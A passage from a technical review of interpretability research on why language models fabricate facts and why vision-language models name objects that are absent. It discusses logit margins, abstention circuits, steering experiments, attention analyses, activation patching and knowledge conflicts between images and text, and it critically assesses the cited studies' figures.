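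When Ruscio and Thompson moved $h$ along $w_a$ until the right token had as much support as in a typical correct answer, that token came first in 83–92% of failures. A random change of the same size worked in at most 0.6%. Weakening the rival token worked in 3–8%, which suggests that the usual problem at the output is weak support for the right token rather than an unusually strong competitor. Common tokens start with an advantage, but removing the part of $h$ associated with word frequency restored the right token in just 2–5% of failures.

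This experiment does not show that the models already had the right answers, because the researchers supplied the answer when they chose the direction $w_a$. The change could work even if the model had not stored the fact. Readable failures were 7–16 percentage points harder to repair than unreadable failures with a similar margin, which suggests that they were not near misses. Getting the first token right also did not guarantee a correct complete answer. The complete answer was correct in only 31–38% of repaired runs and unrepaired failures combined.

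Pairs of prompts give better evidence. For each of 18 to 45 questions per model, the researchers found one prompt format that produced the right answer and another that didn't. When they copied the vector entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failing one, the right token ranked first in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the vector came from a different question. In these cases the weights clearly contained the fact, and the prompt format affected how much support for the right answer reached the output. Late feed-forward layers carried such support in all eight models, while late attention heads had a clear effect in only two.

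### Whether to answer at all

A model that hasn't retrieved a fact can still avoid fabrication by answering "I don't know." Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for what triggers this response in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activation vectors into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time.

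Researchers first sorted basketball players, films, songs and cities by whether the model could state facts about them. In the middle layers, they found some features active almost exclusively for familiar names and others active for unfamiliar ones. "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated a known-entity feature, while the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-entity feature.

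The researchers then artificially strengthened these features to test whether they affect the model's answers. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smaller Gemma 2 model refused almost every question about unfamiliar names, and also one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made refusals slightly rarer, and the model invented details about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

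The features also affect recall. Attention heads that extract attributes attend less to an unfamiliar name, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature on a familiar name reduced those heads' attention to it. Failure to recognise a name can therefore interfere with retrieval as well as trigger a refusal.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features, which lead the model to refuse, is active by default for user questions, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. After the researchers activated the features for known answers, it named a seemingly random sport.

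The same mechanism can produce a fabrication without any intervention by researchers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. His name was familiar enough to prevent a refusal, but the model had not retrieved any paper of his. The model did refuse once the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough. The suppression had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so these features probably account for only part of the behaviour.

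Some models don't refuse by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The model answered 235 correctly, gave 402 wrong answers and refused only 147 times, always on questions about events after its training data ended. Asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named someone other than the winner, Rod Steiger. Kazei found a feature that produced the opening words of a refusal, but no comparable feature that marked a wrong answer. In this model, a fabrication looks like an ordinary attempt to answer when the fact is missing.

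Kazei also pushed the model's activations towards refusal on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. With a strong push, 97% of the new replies opened with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. The opposite push turned most refusals into wrong answers but left at least 93% of correct answers correct. The direction therefore controls how a reply begins and has little influence on whether the model can produce the fact.

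Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining in ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They defined a margin much like the one for right and wrong tokens:

$$\Delta=z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest score of any token that would begin an answer, and $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest score of any token that would begin an admission of ignorance. The sign of $\Delta$ matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. Unanswerable questions had lower margins on average, so the models' activations carried information about which questions had no answer. But the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

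To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer and tuned all the gates together. In the typical model, only about 5% of the components mattered. Those that favoured answering were concentrated in earlier layers, and the later ones that favoured abstention were often too weak to reverse their effect.

Amplifying the components that favour abstaining by up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised refusals of answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even extreme amplification did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions. In contrast, amplifying the components that favour answering removed nearly all refusals of answerable questions.

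None of the three sets of questions in this study quite matches the birthday example. One contains questions that nobody can answer definitively, and the other two supply documents that lack the necessary information. Nguyen and colleagues therefore explain why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it gets an answerable question wrong. The documents are useful for a comparison with images because both are part of a model's input. Each model had a single circuit for all these questions, which hints that the choice to answer may work in much the same way whether the missing evidence should have come from memory or from the input.

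In all the studies, the model's activations already contain signals relevant to abstention before it writes the first word, and changing those activations can turn answers into refusals or refusals into answers. In the Gemma 2 and Claude accounts, the model refuses by default unless the subject is familiar, whereas Qwen3-1.7B answers by default unless something triggers a refusal. Kazei suggests that this difference comes from post-training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. This is plausible, since Llama 3.2 3B, which is not much larger than Qwen3-1.7B, refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly.

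### Relations for which a guess comes easily

Whether a model fabricates also depends on what the question asks. For some relations, one simple formula gets from almost any subject to its attribute. If $s$ is the vector for a subject, such as a landmark, the formula estimates the vector for its attribute, such as the country it is in:

$$\hat{o}=Ws+b$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every landmark. A relation is "linear" to the extent that the same $W$ and $b$ work on new examples. The relation between a landmark and its country is highly linear, while the relation between a company and its chief executive is less so.

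*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The questions were about invented subjects, so the only appropriate response was to decline. One model instead placed the non-existent Tedoso Hall in the United States. The more linear a relation was, the more often the models gave an answer, with correlations across relations of 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model.

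A possible explanation is that the formula works on any vector, including the vector for a name the model has never seen. The result would fall among the vectors for countries, giving the model a plausible answer without a fact to support it. This would fit with relation heads, which also supply answers of the right type without relying on the subject. Lu and colleagues found that models' wrong answers about real subjects were more often plausible when the relation was linear. Models also answered questions about linear relations more accurately, so the structure that makes guessing easy may help them recall facts too.

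The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not alter the linear structure to see whether fabrication changed. Countries are also far fewer and generally better known than chief executives, so they may be easier for a model to guess however it represents the relation. The correlation remained after simple controls for the range of possible answers, but these controls cannot fully rule out this explanation.

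### The components involved

The table describes each component by its job, because a model that describes a photograph has to do similar jobs with different evidence.

| Job | Component in a text model | What interventions found |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the evidence | Early feed-forward layers add stored facts to the subject's vector | Switching them off removed most of the information about the subject |
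| Bring the evidence to the output | Upper attention heads select the attribute and copy it to the last position | Blocking attention to the subject cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60% |
| Suggest a plausible answer without evidence | Relation heads, the advantage of common tokens and perhaps linear relations | Removing the advantage of common tokens rarely restored the right answer; nobody has tested linearity causally |
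| Choose between candidate answers | The final scores, with late feed-forward layers contributing support | Raising support for the right token put it first in most failures |
| Answer or abstain | Familiarity features in the middle layers, and components that favour answering or abstaining | Changing them turned refusals into fabrications and answers into refusals |

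## Why does a vision-language model name objects that are not in the image?

A text model asked for someone's birthday has to get the date from its weights. A captioner has better evidence because the photograph is in its input, but it may still add a car to a picture of a dog in a park. Researchers offer three main explanations. The vision encoder may lose the relevant detail before the backbone receives it. The backbone may receive the detail but make too little use of it. Or training captions may have taught the model false associations, so that it mentions chairs whenever it describes a table.

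These explanations are hard to separate, because prior expectations matter most where the picture is least clear. Suppose a photograph shows a table without a chair. For an ideal observer, the odds that there is a chair are the product of two factors:

$$\frac{P(\text{chair}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{no chair}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{chair})}{P(\text{no chair})}\times\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{chair})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{no chair})}$$

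The first factor on the right is the prior, which reflects how often tables come with chairs, and the second is the visual evidence. If four out of five tables have chairs, the prior odds are 4 to 1. In a well-lit photograph, the bare floor around the table might be 100 times as likely if there is no chair, which reduces the odds to 1 to 25. If the room is dark, the picture might be only twice as likely without a chair, so the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of one. The observer would then name a chair that isn't there, despite weighing the evidence correctly.

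A VLM may not compute anything like this, but the example shows that poor visual evidence can also lead to errors that match expectations. Such errors therefore don't prove that expectations overrode good visual evidence.

### Does the encoder lose the object?

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, tested LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder and language model separately. The encoder comes from CLIP, which gives matching images and texts similar vectors, so CLIP can answer a POPE question without the language model. The researchers used only questions from POPE's random split that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. They turned each question into a caption, so that "Is there an elephant in the image?" became "A photo of an elephant", and measured how similar the caption's vector was to the image's. CLIP was right on 83% of these questions, and Ren and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly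 from the language model.

The other reported figures undermine this conclusion for object hallucination. CLIP's precision was 83.7% and its recall 98.3%. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that in about 82% of the failures, the object was in the picture and LLaVA-1.5 had missed it. CLIP detected nearly all of those objects, but it rejected only about 15% of the absent objects that LLaVA-1.5 had wrongly said were present. A lenient similarity threshold may be the cause, since it would make CLIP answer "yes" to almost anything. Whatever the cause, the experiment mostly shows that LLaVA-1.5 overlooks objects that its encoder detects, not that it names objects that are absent.

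Probes provide better evidence. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a black patch to cover one object in each of 500 pictures from COCO's training set, which many developers use to train VLMs. They trained probes on the activations for normal pictures and tested them on the edited ones. For the image positions, the probes were 100% accurate at first and still 94.9% accurate deep in the backbone. The model's own answers were right only 80.8% of the time, so it sometimes gave wrong answers even though its activations contained information that the object was missing.

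Li and colleagues place the fault in the unembedding matrix. The probes don't establish this, because they averaged the vectors over many positions, whereas the unembedding matrix acts only on the vector at the last position. The information may have been present at the image positions without reaching the position where the answer begins. This would resemble a text model's failure to recall a fact it has stored.

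*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on six visual tasks, such as estimating depth or deciding which of four points in one picture corresponds to a point in another. The vision encoders' features were good enough to solve these tasks, but the VLMs often performed no better than chance. Probing the visual information at every layer of the language-model backbone gave about the same accuracy as probing the encoder, so the information had not degraded along the way. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. Fine-tuning the language model alone improved performance more than fine-tuning any other single part of the VLM.

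None of these tasks involves naming an object. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), VLMs used visual information much better when they could attach a name to it, and did worse with unfamiliar shapes and faces even when their activations contained the information they needed. Cars and chairs have familiar names, so the gap that Fu and colleagues measured may be much larger than any gap behind object hallucination.

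The language model backbone can also make up for weak vision. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied three VLMs with CLIP encoders. They disabled some of the attention through which image patches gain information about their surroundings, and the backbone largely compensated for the loss. A backbone that fills gaps this way will often be right, but it could also name a chair in a dark room that has none.

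Better visual input seems to reduce the error. LLaVA-NeXT, which divides large pictures into sections to preserve detail, correctly rejected 66.2% of the objects that Li and colleagues had covered up, compared with 49.0% for LLaVA-1.5 (both with 7 billion parameters). The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 reached only 51.0%. The two generations differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the fault does not lie only in the unembedding matrix.

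### What training teaches about chairs

If a model learned from its training pictures that certain objects belong together, it should make mistakes when one of them is missing. On the pictures with black patches, which test this directly, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 73% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Li and colleagues also report that models hallucinate more often on images from their training data than on new ones, which should not happen if the only problem were poor vision.

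While captioning a picture of a person, a bed and a remote control, a model gave the words "TV" and "laptop" higher scores than the names of objects that seldom appear with a remote control. None of these objects was in the picture.

To remove the bias, Li and colleagues collected captions in which a model had invented objects and trained it to be less likely to produce those passages. They changed only the unembedding matrix, about 2% of the parameters. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 then answered "no" for 84.2% of the covered objects, up from 49.0%. However, the published figures imply that it recognised only about 82% of the objects that were present, down from 95.4%. Much of the improvement therefore came from answering "no" more often. But the method also reduced invented objects in captions, which don't involve yes-or-no answers.

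Ren and colleagues looked for the language prior in another way, by removing the image. If the prior determines an answer, the model's probabilities should hardly change when the image is gone. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_m\,\|\,p_u)=\sum_y p_m(y)\log\frac{p_m(y)}{p_u(y)}$$

where $p_m(y)$ is the probability of token $y$ with the image and $p_u(y)$ the probability without it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. For LLaVA-1.5, it averaged 1.20 when the model answered correctly and 0.46 when it hallucinated. The image did have less influence on the wrong answers. But it would also have little influence on an ideal observer if the picture were dark, so the result fits weak evidence as well as a prior that is too strong.

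Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, tried to weigh the causes against one another. For each photograph, their benchmark, HalluScope, has a question about an object that is present, one about a random absent object and one about an absent object that would fit the scene. To choose the last of these, they calculated how strongly pairs of objects are associated:

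$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This measure, pointwise mutual information, is positive when two objects appear together more often than they would by chance. For each absent object, the researchers added up its associations with every object in the picture. For a baseball scene with a bat, a belt and sunglasses, this procedure picked a baseball cap as the plausible object, and the random object was a statue. A final question assumed that the cap was there: "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" The model passed if it pointed out that there was no cap.

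The table gives the percentage of correct responses on about 3,000 photographs.

| Model | Object present | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | False assumption in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

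Khayatan and colleagues infer that the models' vision is mostly adequate, that learned associations cause more errors than poor vision does, and that assumptions in the question cause the most. The ranking is the same for all five models, but the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of learned associations from those of poor vision. Plausible objects are often harder to rule out by sight as well as more expected. For example, a batter's helmet looks a lot like a baseball cap, while nothing on the field looks like a statue. Plausible objects are also more likely to be in the picture undetected, because the researchers relied on an object detector and another VLM to confirm that they were absent.

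Prompts that falsely assume an object is present are a separate problem. To answer correctly, a model has to contradict the user, and it may fail to do so even when it could have rejected the object in a plain yes/no question. False assumptions also can't explain why a model invents a car when asked to "Describe this image", since that prompt mentions no objects.

### Does the image get too little attention?

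Another popular explanation is that the model attends too little to the image. This is easy to check from the attention weights. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO photographs and recorded how much it attended to the image as it produced each word.

For words that name objects, attention to the image was high in the first one or two layers, low until about layer 19 and high again in layers 20–27, then dropped in the last few layers. For other words, it was low after the first layers. In layers 20–27, attention to the image was about as high for invented objects as for real ones. A supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports the same result for three more models, including Qwen2-VL, although the exact layers differ.

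The image positions that received the most attention differed in content. When the model wrote "suitcase" about a real suitcase, the logit lens translated these positions into "suit" and "lug", presumably the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". When the model named a mobile phone that was not in the image, these positions showed a blurry patch of ground, and the logit lens did not translate them into anything like a phone.

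Wang and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that flags an object if none of the three image positions with the most attention translates into a word similar to the object's name. About 79% of the objects it flagged were invented, and it caught about 80% of all invented objects. A detector based on the amount of attention in layers 5–18 did worse, with an F1 score of 0.68 against 0.79. It may still have picked up some real signal, and the finding of equal attention applies only to the later layers.

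Next, the researchers covered the parts of the picture that the model had attended to most and asked it for a new description. About two thirds of the invented objects disappeared. Wang and colleagues attribute these to visual uncertainty, because the model had usually attended to something blurred or ambiguous. In one picture of a woman and a girl under an umbrella, the model had apparently mentioned a handbag because of folds in clothing.

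The models still named the other third of the invented objects, and the attention moved elsewhere. Wang and colleagues attribute these objects to expectations about the scene. For example, when one of the models added a microwave to its description of a kitchen, the logit lens translated the image position with the most attention as "vent". The activations there matched an object that was in the kitchen, even though the model wrote "microwave".

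The ratio of two to one is only a rough guide. Covering part of a picture can change the whole description. When the handbag disappeared, for example, the description also changed from one parked car to two. Some invented objects would therefore probably disappear wherever the patch was placed. A patch may also leave other ambiguous regions uncovered, so an object that persists could still have a visual cause. Expectations may have contributed even to the handbag, since they would help explain why the model described folds of clothing as a handbag rather than a cat.

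*Seeing but Not Believing* reports that when VLMs from several major families answered questions about pictures, their deeper layers attended to the region with the relevant evidence even when the answer was wrong. This is possible because an attention weight determines how much a head copies from a position, but not what it copies or what later layers do with it.

### Attention heads against feed-forward layers

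Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, asked which components turn a correct answer into a wrong one. By applying the logit lens before and after each component added its output to the running vector, the researchers could measure whether the component favoured the right answer:

$$C=\Delta z_{\text{right}}-\Delta z_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the change in a token's score, so $C$ is positive if the component pushes the model towards the right answer. The figures below are averages for LLaVA-1.5 on questions from POPE's adversarial split.

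| | Attention, all layers | Feed-forward, all layers | Feed-forward, layers 16–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 correct answers | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |
| 10 wrong answers | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

On this evidence, the attention heads bring in visual information that favours the right answer, and feed-forward layers sometimes reverse its effect. Guo and colleagues conclude that the middle feed-forward layers are the source of the language prior. This is a natural idea because feed-forward layers also supply stored facts in text models, and "tables have chairs" is a kind of stored fact.

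These data don't establish that the feed-forward layers' contribution to the errors comes from language. There are only ten errors, and in each one some component had to push towards the wrong answer. When the model was correct, the same layers gave the strongest support to the right answer, so they may just amplify whatever the attention heads deliver, including an unclear visual signal. To attribute the layers' contribution to language, one would have to show that it stays the same when the image changes.

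Weakening these layers does not help much, which suggests that they are not the main source of the error. In LLaVA-1.5, weakening the output of one feed-forward layer raised the F1 score on the adversarial questions from 84.2 to 84.6. The score also changed little in newer models, rising from 88.0 to 88.2 in Qwen3-VL and falling from 88.5 to 88.2 in InternVL3. The effect on LLaVA-1.5's captions was larger, with the share that included an invented object falling from 49.8% to 46.6%, but in InternVL3 this share rose from 29.2% to 31.0%.

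### Two pathways

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed causal study. It applied activation patching to five VLMs with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-v1.6, Llama-3.2-Vision and two sizes of InternVL3. Each model answered 1,000 questions from POPE's adversarial split.

For every question, the researchers compared three kinds of run:

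- In the clean run, the model processed the image and the question normally.
- In the corrupted run, they added enough random noise to the visual tokens to reduce the model's accuracy to chance.
- In the patched run, they kept the noise but restored the output of one component from the clean run. A component was either all the attention heads of one layer or its feed-forward layer.

The outcome is again the margin between the scores of the right and the wrong answer. The indirect effect of a component $C$ is the change in this margin, $\Delta$, when the researchers restore it:

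$$\text{IE}(C)=\Delta_{\text{patched}}(C)-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the model is asked whether the image contains a car, and the right answer is "no". With the noise, the margin is 0, so the model favours neither answer. If restoring a feed-forward layer raises the margin to 1.5, that layer has an indirect effect of 1.5, because it carries information from the image that favours "no".

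Liu and colleagues then compared each component's average effect in two groups of questions about absent objects, those the model correctly answered with "no" and those where it hallucinated. They assigned a component to a "visual grounding pathway" if its effect was larger for the correct answers, and to a "hallucination pathway" if its effect was larger for the hallucinations. In both cases, the difference had to be statistically significant and greater than 0.3 standard deviations. Every model had both pathways, with 26 to 48 components in total. These made up between about a third of the model's components (in Qwen3-VL) and three quarters (in LLaVA).

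Liu and colleagues report that the hallucination pathway tends to lie in early layers and at the two ends of the network, and the grounding pathway from the middle onwards. There are many exceptions, such as Qwen3-VL, where the strongest grounding component is the first feed-forward layer. The arrangement also differs between models, even between the two sizes of InternVL3. The researchers take this to mean that the pathways develop when a VLM is trained and do not come from a particular architecture or backbone.

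Liu and colleagues found that components of the grounding pathway had a positive average effect in all five models when the models answered correctly, from 0.13 to 1.59. When the models hallucinated, the average effect of the same components was negative, from −0.07 to −1.08. They conclude that visual evidence is present in these cases, but that the components that normally carry it have come to carry the wrong answer.

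However, the method makes a reversal likely. Patching copies activations from the clean run, and when the model hallucinates, the clean run ends in the wrong answer. Restoring any component that helped to produce that answer should therefore lower the margin. The selection also makes a reversal more likely, because a component was included in the grounding pathway only if its effect was larger for correct answers. The reversal does show that the same components help to determine the answer whether it is right or wrong, but not whether they lost good visual evidence or never received it.

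### What happens when researchers suppress a pathway

As a stronger test, Liu and colleagues intervened in normal runs, multiplying the outputs of the hallucination pathway by 0.25 or 0.5. They chose the factor on a separate set of questions. For LLaVA, they weakened only the ten strongest components, because weakening all 30 reduced accuracy by nine percentage points. In the table, "False yes" is the share of absent objects that the model said were present. The last column is calculated from the published figures, given that half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present.

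| Model | False yes | Relative reduction | Accuracy | Present objects missed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 52% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 15% → 22% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 40% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 18% → 20% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 76% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 12% → 26% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 64% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 8% → 22% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 42% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 9% → 16% |

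Suppression cut object hallucination by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. Accuracy stayed almost the same because the models also missed more of the objects that were in the image, which offset the drop in hallucinations. Llama-3.2-Vision, for example, answered "yes" for far fewer absent objects but missed about twice as many present ones. Suppression mostly made the models less likely to answer "yes", and improved their ability to tell present objects from absent ones only a little, if at all.

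The choice of components to weaken still matters. In the three models where the researchers weakened the same number of randomly chosen components, hallucination rose by three points on average. Switching off the grounding pathway reduced all five models to chance. The two pathways therefore have different functions, though the "hallucination pathway" could be described more modestly as a set of components that bias the model towards "yes". Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in text models, where some components bias the model towards answering and others towards abstaining.

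Liu and colleagues also tried pushing activations along a single direction, as Kazei did to produce refusals in a text model. With directions taken from probes, this reduced hallucination by 4.1 points on average, while weakening the components reduced it by 7.4 points. In the hallucination pathway, the strongest direction accounted for only 45–69% of the variation associated with hallucination, so one direction cannot capture the whole effect.

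The researchers then applied the same intervention, without further adjustment, to questions from AMBER about three kinds of error:

- For objects, hallucination fell by 10–42% in four of the five models.
- For relations between objects, it fell by 36–47% in Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and the smaller InternVL3, but by only 6% in LLaVA. It rose slightly in the larger InternVL3.
- For attributes such as colour, it fell by 23% in Llama-3.2-Vision and 17% in the smaller InternVL3, with little or no improvement in the others.

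The right answer to all of these AMBER questions was "no", so a model could improve just by saying "no" more often. This can't fully explain the results for Qwen3-VL, which improved greatly on relations but not on attributes. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors about objects and relations come mainly from associations, while a wrong colour may come from imprecise vision. If they are right, object hallucination may have more in common with errors in text than with some other visual errors.

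### Do language priors override the image?

Many of these studies conclude that language priors override visual evidence, and part of this claim is well supported. Models favour objects that usually appear together, and Li and colleagues used probes to show that a model can answer "yes" even when its activations contain information that the object is missing.

In many of these errors, however, prior expectations fill a gap in the visual evidence rather than override clear evidence. In the masking experiment, most of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 invented seemed to depend on an ambiguous part of the picture, and CLIP also accepted most of the absent objects that LLaVA-1.5 accepted. Either better vision or a weaker prior could prevent such errors.

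It is also unclear how much of the prior comes from language. A backbone can learn from text alone that tables have chairs. But the VLM then learns this again from captioned images, and a vision encoder like CLIP, also trained on captioned images, may represent a table partly as a thing with chairs. If the association comes from the text-only backbone, the same stored knowledge could contribute to both object hallucination and factual fabrication. If it comes from training on images, the two errors may look alike but have separate sources. One could test this by giving the original backbone and the finished VLM a description of the scene and asking each what else is likely to be there. If the VLM's hallucinated objects matched its own answers much better than the backbone's, that would point to training on images.

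Sometimes the image even prevails over the model's own text. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Lie*, asked the VLM Idefics2 whether a picture of a cyclist contained a motorcycle and had it describe the evidence before it answered. The model wrote that there was a motorcycle and then concluded that the answer was "No". To find out why, the researchers calculated how much the image changed the log-probability of the final answer when the written evidence stayed the same:

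$$S=\log P(\text{answer}\mid\text{image, written evidence})-\log P(\text{answer}\mid\text{written evidence})$$

The value was very high, meaning "No" was much more likely with the image than without it. The model had invented an object in its description, but the image still led it to the correct answer. A test of only the final answer would have recorded no error.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, is the only model used in both of Ren and colleagues' component tests, in Guo and colleagues' analysis of feed-forward layers and in the masking experiment's measurement of the two-to-one ratio. It is also an extreme case, since it did worst of the five models in HalluScope on plausible objects and on false assumptions. The study of the two pathways includes the more recent Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, but only in versions with 8 or 14 billion parameters.

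Results for larger models are scarce and inconsistent. When Li and colleagues covered objects with black patches, Qwen2-VL rejected 94.2% of the covered objects at 2 billion parameters, 77.8% at 7 billion and 64.2% at 72 billion. This decline would fit a prior that grows stronger as the backbone gets larger. But size made almost no difference in InternVL2, which rejected 64–65% at 4, 8 and 26 billion parameters.

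## Does a model treat a contradicting image as it treats a contradicting document?

Suppose one person gives a VLM a short article that says "Rex the dog has five legs", and another gives it a photograph of a five-legged dog. Both ask how many legs the dog has. The right answer is "five" both times, because the question is about the dog in the input. But the model's parametric knowledge that dogs have four legs favours "four", which researchers call a knowledge conflict. Answering "four" would be a faithfulness error in both cases, so we can compare the two modalities using the same standard of truth.

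The comparison is still imperfect because the model can copy the word "five" from the article but has to find and count the legs in the photograph. It could get the photograph wrong just because it counts badly.

### Copying from a text or recalling a fact

When a text model answers the question about Rex, attention heads can copy "five" from the article to the last position. Other components support "four", including late feed-forward layers and the heads that extract stored attributes from the vector for "dog". In 2024, Francesco Ortu and other researchers described such cases in text models as a competition, in a paper called *Competition of Mechanisms*. Because the components' outputs add up, the margin between the two answers is, apart from a final rescaling, a sum with one term per component:

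$$z_{\text{five}}-z_{\text{four}}=\sum_c o_c\cdot(w_{\text{five}}-w_{\text{four}})$$

$o_c$ is the output of component $c$, and $w_{\text{five}}$ and $w_{\text{four}}$ are the unembedding directions of the two words. If the copying heads contribute +5 and everything else contributes −3, the margin is +2 and the model answers "five". If the sentence about Rex is deep inside a long article and the copying heads contribute only +2, the margin is −1 and the model answers "four".

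Sometimes the text contains no answer to copy. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists. Each question gave a short biography that fitted both, then a fact that ruled one out. One question describes a physicist who made major contributions but did *not* formulate special relativity, and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the options. A model that follows the strong association between relativity and Einstein will choose Einstein despite the "not".

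Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time on 2,925 such questions. The models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

Hu and colleagues also derive a condition for such errors. In simplified notation, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{Einstein}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{Fermi}\mid\text{prompt})}\gtrsim\frac{\pi_E}{\pi_F}\times\frac{c_E}{c_F}$$

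where $\pi_E$ and $\pi_F$ measure how common the association behind each answer was in the training text, and $c_E$ and $c_F$ are the probabilities of each answer if the model relies on that association. If the association with Einstein was much more common, the model will probably choose Einstein. However, the derivation assumes that the prompt does nothing to change the relative plausibility of the two candidates once it has named them. In other words, it assumes that the model ignores the decisive fact. The formula therefore describes what happens when a model relies on frequency, but doesn't explain why it does so.

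The same paper also tests models on everyday decisions. A typical problem is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions where a tempting option violated a practical constraint, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These results are only behavioural, and the prompts conflict with a learned association more than with a stored fact. But they show that expectations can outweigh a text when the model has to do more than copy a word from it.

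### A wolf howling at the sun

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied the same competition with images and started from a collection of 500 pictures of absurd scenes. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote the beginning of a sentence that common sense and the picture would complete differently. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the sentence begins "The wolf is howling at the".

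Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) gave "moon" probabilities of 78% and 100%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and 0.02%, and "sun" became the more likely word in both models. Across more than 430 examples per model, the common-sense word outscored the word that fitted the picture in only about a quarter of cases.

This does not mean that images override knowledge three quarters of the time in general. The researchers removed ambiguous examples in which the unusual word already scored higher without the picture, and they chose the word for the picture based on what the model favoured when given the picture. The sentences also don't mention a picture, so neither "moon" nor "sun" is clearly an error.

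Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to each component's output and found that the attention layers tended to favour the picture, while the feed-forward layers tended to favour stored knowledge. Only a few attention heads, mostly in the last layers, strongly favoured either one. The 20 heads that most favoured the picture directed about 60% of their attention to image positions, compared with just under 30% for the 20 that most favoured stored knowledge and 22% for the average head.

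To test whether these heads affect the answer, the researchers changed their attention weights at the last position:

$$a_{\text{image}}\leftarrow(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{image}}\qquad a_{\text{text}}\leftarrow(1+\lambda)\,a_{\text{text}}$$

They applied the first change to the heads that favoured the picture and the second to the heads that favoured stored knowledge. A positive $\lambda$ should therefore make the common-sense word more likely. With a positive $\lambda$, the share of common-sense answers rose from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 18% (24% elsewhere in the paper) to 83% in Gemma 3. A negative $\lambda$ reduced LLaVA-NeXT's share to 16%. The same changes to 100 random heads had little effect. Because the researchers changed both groups of heads at once, the experiment does not show how much each group contributed.

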